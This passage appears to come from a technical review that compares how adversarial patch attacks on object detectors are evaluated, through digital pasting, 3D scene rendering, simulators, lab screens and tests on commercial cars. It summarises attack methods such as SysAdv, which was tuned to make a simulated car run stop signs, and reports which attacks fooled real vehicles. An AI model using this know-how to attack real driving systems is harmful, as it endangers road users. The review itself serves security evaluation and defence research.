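Low success rates can mean that the attack was weak. Hingun and colleagues were surprised by how low theirs were, so they checked for this. They made a separate patch for each sign, tried patches made for other detectors, and added random colour changes and noise during optimisation. Separate patches raised the success rate on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%, and on DINO from 0.1% to 2.7%. Patches made for other detectors mostly did worse than those made for the detector under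 attack, and the random changes made little difference. They tentatively concluded that the adversarially trained detectors are robust.

However, a patch made for the adversarially trained YOLOF succeeded against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN 7.0% of the time, more often than the patch made for that detector. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when an attack without access to a model succeeds more often than one with full access. The gap is small, but 16.0% is a safer figure to quote than 5.1%. Hingun and colleagues call 16.0% an upper bound, but it isn't a proven maximum.

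On the full benchmark, the trained DINO oddly missed more signs without a patch (9.4%) than with a small one (1.8%). Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to patches. If the detector has learned to treat a patch as a hint that a sign is present, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a different kind of attack.

They also conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. This holds for the ten-inch patch, but with the two large patches, attacks on all three ordinary detectors succeeded at least 82% of the time.

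### Moving the camera through a rebuilt scene

Each photograph in REAP has one fixed viewpoint. Yuan and Zhang wanted to know where a patch works as the camera moves, so their AdvScene method places it in a 3D model of a real scene:

1. A program turns photographs from many positions into a model made of small, soft-edged, coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting.
2. An existing attack optimises a patch on one of the views, the "anchor".
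3. AdvScene recolours the blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones to reproduce the patch. It keeps the new blobs close to the surface so that the patch can't float in front of the object.
4. It renders the scene from other positions and records where the attack succeeds.

The result is the patch's "operational envelope", the set of all camera positions and settings at which the attack succeeds. Someone protecting a camera at a known spot can use this more directly than an average success rate, because it shows whether the attack succeeds there.

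To validate AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They then recreated every view twice, once by rendering it with AdvScene and once by pasting on a patch tilted to match the view. The table shows how often each version of the attack succeeded.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed | Pasted | AdvScene |
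|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
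| All views | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference from the printed patch. Over all views, agreement is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasting. Both figures are inflated because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging the agreement over the eight separate rows gives 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for pasting, which widens AdvScene's lead from 5.8 to 12.7 percentage points.

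Pasting is least accurate at close range and a steep angle, where the pasted patch succeeds in 59.85% of views and the printed patch almost never works. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting preserves a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when seen from the side. This can't fully explain the gap, because the printed patch did best at steep angles from 1 to 3 metres. Perhaps different objects dominate the results at the two distances.

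Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene considerably overestimates the attack's strength, and simple pasting is more accurate. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their main conclusions on shorter distances. This is a serious limitation for road signs, which a car has to detect from much further away. The validation also used an image classifier and attacks that force a chosen label, so it doesn't directly show how well AdvScene predicts whether a detector will miss an object.

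The same caution applies to Yuan and Zhang's larger experiments, in which they rendered 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes, and used YOLOv8 and RT-DETR as the detectors. Attacks generally weakened as the camera moved away from the anchor view, and the same patch worked over a different range of views on each detector. In tests on a classifier, randomly varying perspective and scale during optimisation widened this range far more than requiring printable colours or smoothness did. If the attacker in a pasted test skips these variations, the test could therefore use a patch that works in almost no real view.

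### Simulation under identical conditions

A simulator can place every attack in exactly the same scene, including the shadows, which is practically impossible outdoors. Lian and colleagues used one to compare 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. The 7,200 images per attack combine three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations.

Their main metric is recall, because missed objects are what a hiding attack aims for. They define attack success as the relative loss:

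success = 1 − recall under attack / recall on clean images

If a detector finds 80% of clean cars and 40% of attacked ones, the attack scores 50%. The metric ignores false alarms.

Attacks on vehicles reduced the average recall of detectors by up to half, while attacks on people reduced it by less than a fifth. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks worked better because they were designed to account for 3D shape, whereas most attacks on people used flat patches. The strongest attack on people was AdvTexture, which covers the person's clothes. Recent YOLO models, EfficientNet and RTMDet resisted most of the vehicle attacks.

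Many attacks did worse than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the detectors were newer and the conditions were harder, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. The attackers had made the patterns for other, mostly older detectors, so the test measures how well attacks transfer between detectors. The APDE benchmark instead uses a new patch for each detector. A YOLO model that looks robust in the simulator might do badly against a patch made for it. Lian and colleagues also didn't test the kind of defences compared in APDE.

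Doubts about transfer predate these simulations. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (2022), Labarbarie and colleagues questioned how dangerous physical attacks were. They wrote that no published attack made without full access to the detector had both affected the surrounding scene and passed a realistic physical test of its robustness to both lighting and geometry. They used their own framework to test three attacks on PASCAL VOC photographs, varying the image transformations and how much the attacker knew about the detector.

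### A screen and cardboard celebrities

Physical tests are hard to repeat, because people move and daylight changes. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) worked in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and replaced the people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs and the printed patches with a flat screen. This let them show each patch in exactly the same place. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. For each patch, they took the detector's highest confidence score in each frame and averaged these scores across frames.

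The protocol includes two controls, a black screen and a screen showing random noise. The detector was generally less confident about the more distant cut-outs even when the screen showed a control, so a low score at 9 metres is only partly due to the attack.

Bagley and colleagues built the protocol to test patches made of small areas of uniform colour, which should survive changes of scale better than fine detail. When pasted into INRIA-Person images, their best patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to 16.28, compared with 24.97 for AdvPatch and 92.23 for random noise. The new patches also tended to beat AdvPatch on the screen, so the ranking was mostly the same in both tests.

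The strength of the attacks carried over less well. Their effect rose and fell with distance instead of weakening steadily, which Bagley and colleagues attribute to other factors, such as ambient light and losses in the camera. They also tried the patches on detectors other than YOLOv2. Pasted patches transferred fairly well to some, but the physical results were "not good enough to be reported".

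The controls make the tests somewhat less realistic. A screen emits its own light and leaves out the effects of printing, and clothing on a cardboard figure doesn't crease. In less controlled trials with real people, both kinds of patch failed to hide the person in most poses and positions. A single video from such a trial could make a patch look either very effective or useless.

Even so, the protocol produces numbers, which many physical tests don't. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests patches pasted into images, placed on simulated trucks, and printed. It reports mAP for the pasted patches but only example pictures for the other two tests. The pictures show that the attack can work, but not how often, so they don't support the paper's statement that it "consistently achieves high attack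 success rates" in the physical world.

### Do defences keep their order?

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is one of the few studies to test many defences on both pasted and printed patches. For the physical part, they printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone, at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light, and from angles between −90 and 90 degrees. That is an average of 18 frames per patch, too few to show every patch from even two angles at all 15 combinations of distance and light.

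Printed patches were weaker than pasted ones. Pasted patches left undefended detectors with a mean AP of 30.74, while with printed patches and no defence, AP rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved away. Brighter light also weakened the attacks. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of the front, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. An average over all angles would hide much of this drop, because two thirds of the range lies outside those 30 degrees.

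Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences which do well on digital images "also generally demonstrate robustness in the physical world", and they show LGS and NAPGuard removing printed patches. But they report that PAD, which had the second-highest mean AP in the digital test, did worse than many other defences on printed patches. It found the patches but often masked the people as well.

PAD's drop is unlikely to be particular to these 540 frames. In the APEX tests, PAD also did better than Jedi on pasted patches and worse on printed ones, and it again masked out people's bodies. Jedi's own results against adversarial clothes were far better in rendered images than in filmed footage.

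A further reason may be that PAD's JPEG test relies on a pasted patch having a different compression history from the photograph around it. A camera captures a printed patch and the person wearing it in a single exposure and compresses them together, so this clue should be weaker. Zheng and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they could by photographing the pasted images from a screen, which would give the whole picture the same compression history, and running PAD again.

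If the explanation is right, pasting a patch into an image can favour the defence as well as the attacker. Full brightness and a front-facing view make the patch stronger, but artificial edges and mismatched compression make it easier to find. These effects may not cancel out, and they affect each defence differently. In a physical test, performance would drop most for a defence that looks for traces of editing.

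"Generally" is therefore too strong for the evidence. Defences that are good at finding pasted patches often find printed ones too, and complete failure on pasted patches is a bad sign. But one of the benchmark's three leaders lost its place outdoors or indoors in tests that needed only a printer and a phone, and those three were less than a point apart on the digital benchmark. A buyer can't use the digital ranking to choose among them for a real camera.

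### What a missed frame does to a vehicle

Even a filmed test covers only the detector, but a car also has software that tracks objects from frame to frame, plans and brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, added those stages. They printed stop signs carrying patches from published attacks, filmed them from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and randomly deleted its detections of the sign at those rates.

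The car stopped correctly in every run. This is striking, because one of the attacks, RP2 on YOLOv2, had an average success rate of 71.2%. But the detection rates for that attack explain most of the contrast:

| Distance | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | Over 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign detected, no patch | 100% | 100% | 71.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Sign detected, RP2 patch | 58.2% | 90.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 0–0.1% |

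The 71.2% is the share of missed frames averaged over nine distance ranges. Five of these ranges lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never detected the ordinary sign either. Without a patch, the same average is 66.4%, so the patch added less than five points, all of them within the last 10 metres. Yuan and Zhang avoid this problem for hiding attacks by subtracting the failures that occur without a patch.

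The SIB attack on YOLOv3 better illustrates how success in individual frames can differ from an effect on driving. The attack succeeded in 53.1% of all frames. However, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found the sign 90.4% of the time at distances of 15 to 20 metres. The tracker therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake, and the misses at other distances did not affect whether it stopped.

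SysAdv, an attack by Wang, Luo and colleagues that was later used against AdROD, optimises the patch only for the distances that matter, from the car's braking distance to the furthest point at which the detector can detect the sign. It also samples sign sizes according to how often they appear from a moving car. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at a size of s pixels is proportional to 1/s², so small, distant views are far more common than large ones.

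With these changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. For one attack on YOLOv3, the average success rate per frame could not alone have predicted the violation rates. It rose only from 53.3% to 70.4%, while violations rose from zero to 40% at 25 mph and to 100% at 30 mph.

The original result of zero also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a further test at 35 mph, an unmodified attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car braked at 6.0 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. The result depends on the target object as well. An older adversarial T-shirt, without the SysAdv changes, led to collisions with pedestrians in 47% of runs.

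The simulation may overstate the car's performance because it deletes each detection independently. If the detector misses 9.6% of frames, this makes the chance of six misses in a row less than one in a million. But consecutive frames look alike, so real misses probably come in runs.

### Patches against cars on sale

Commercial cars are harder still to attack because the attacker doesn't know which detector they use. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system and described its effect as consistent in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues, whose formula for cars that remember signs appears earlier in this report, tried to find out how general such results are. They used three hiding attacks to optimise patches against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested the patches on stop signs and 25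 mph speed-limit signs with four car models from 2023 and 2024.

Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers. The order changed too:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
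|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against stop signs on the same car. The 2019 result is compatible with the low overall rate, because one vulnerable product is enough to confirm that published attacks can work on the road. Two successes are too few to establish which attack is best.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory for signs is a major reason for the low rate, but their results show that it can't be the only one. The only car without such a memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has one for stop signs. The attacks' poor transfer to an unknown detector may matter more. The tests also took place at 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars many more frames in which to detect the sign than they would have at normal speed.

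These vehicle studies tested attacks rather than patch defences, but the same reasoning applies to a defence that restores only some of the missing detections. Baidu Apollo's tracker, one of those whose settings Wang, Luo and colleagues examined, registers an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Suppose that two defences each restore detection of a sign in half of the frames. If the first does so in every other frame, the tracker never registers the sign. If the second alternates between four frames with a detection and four without, the tracker registers the sign after the first four frames and never drops it.
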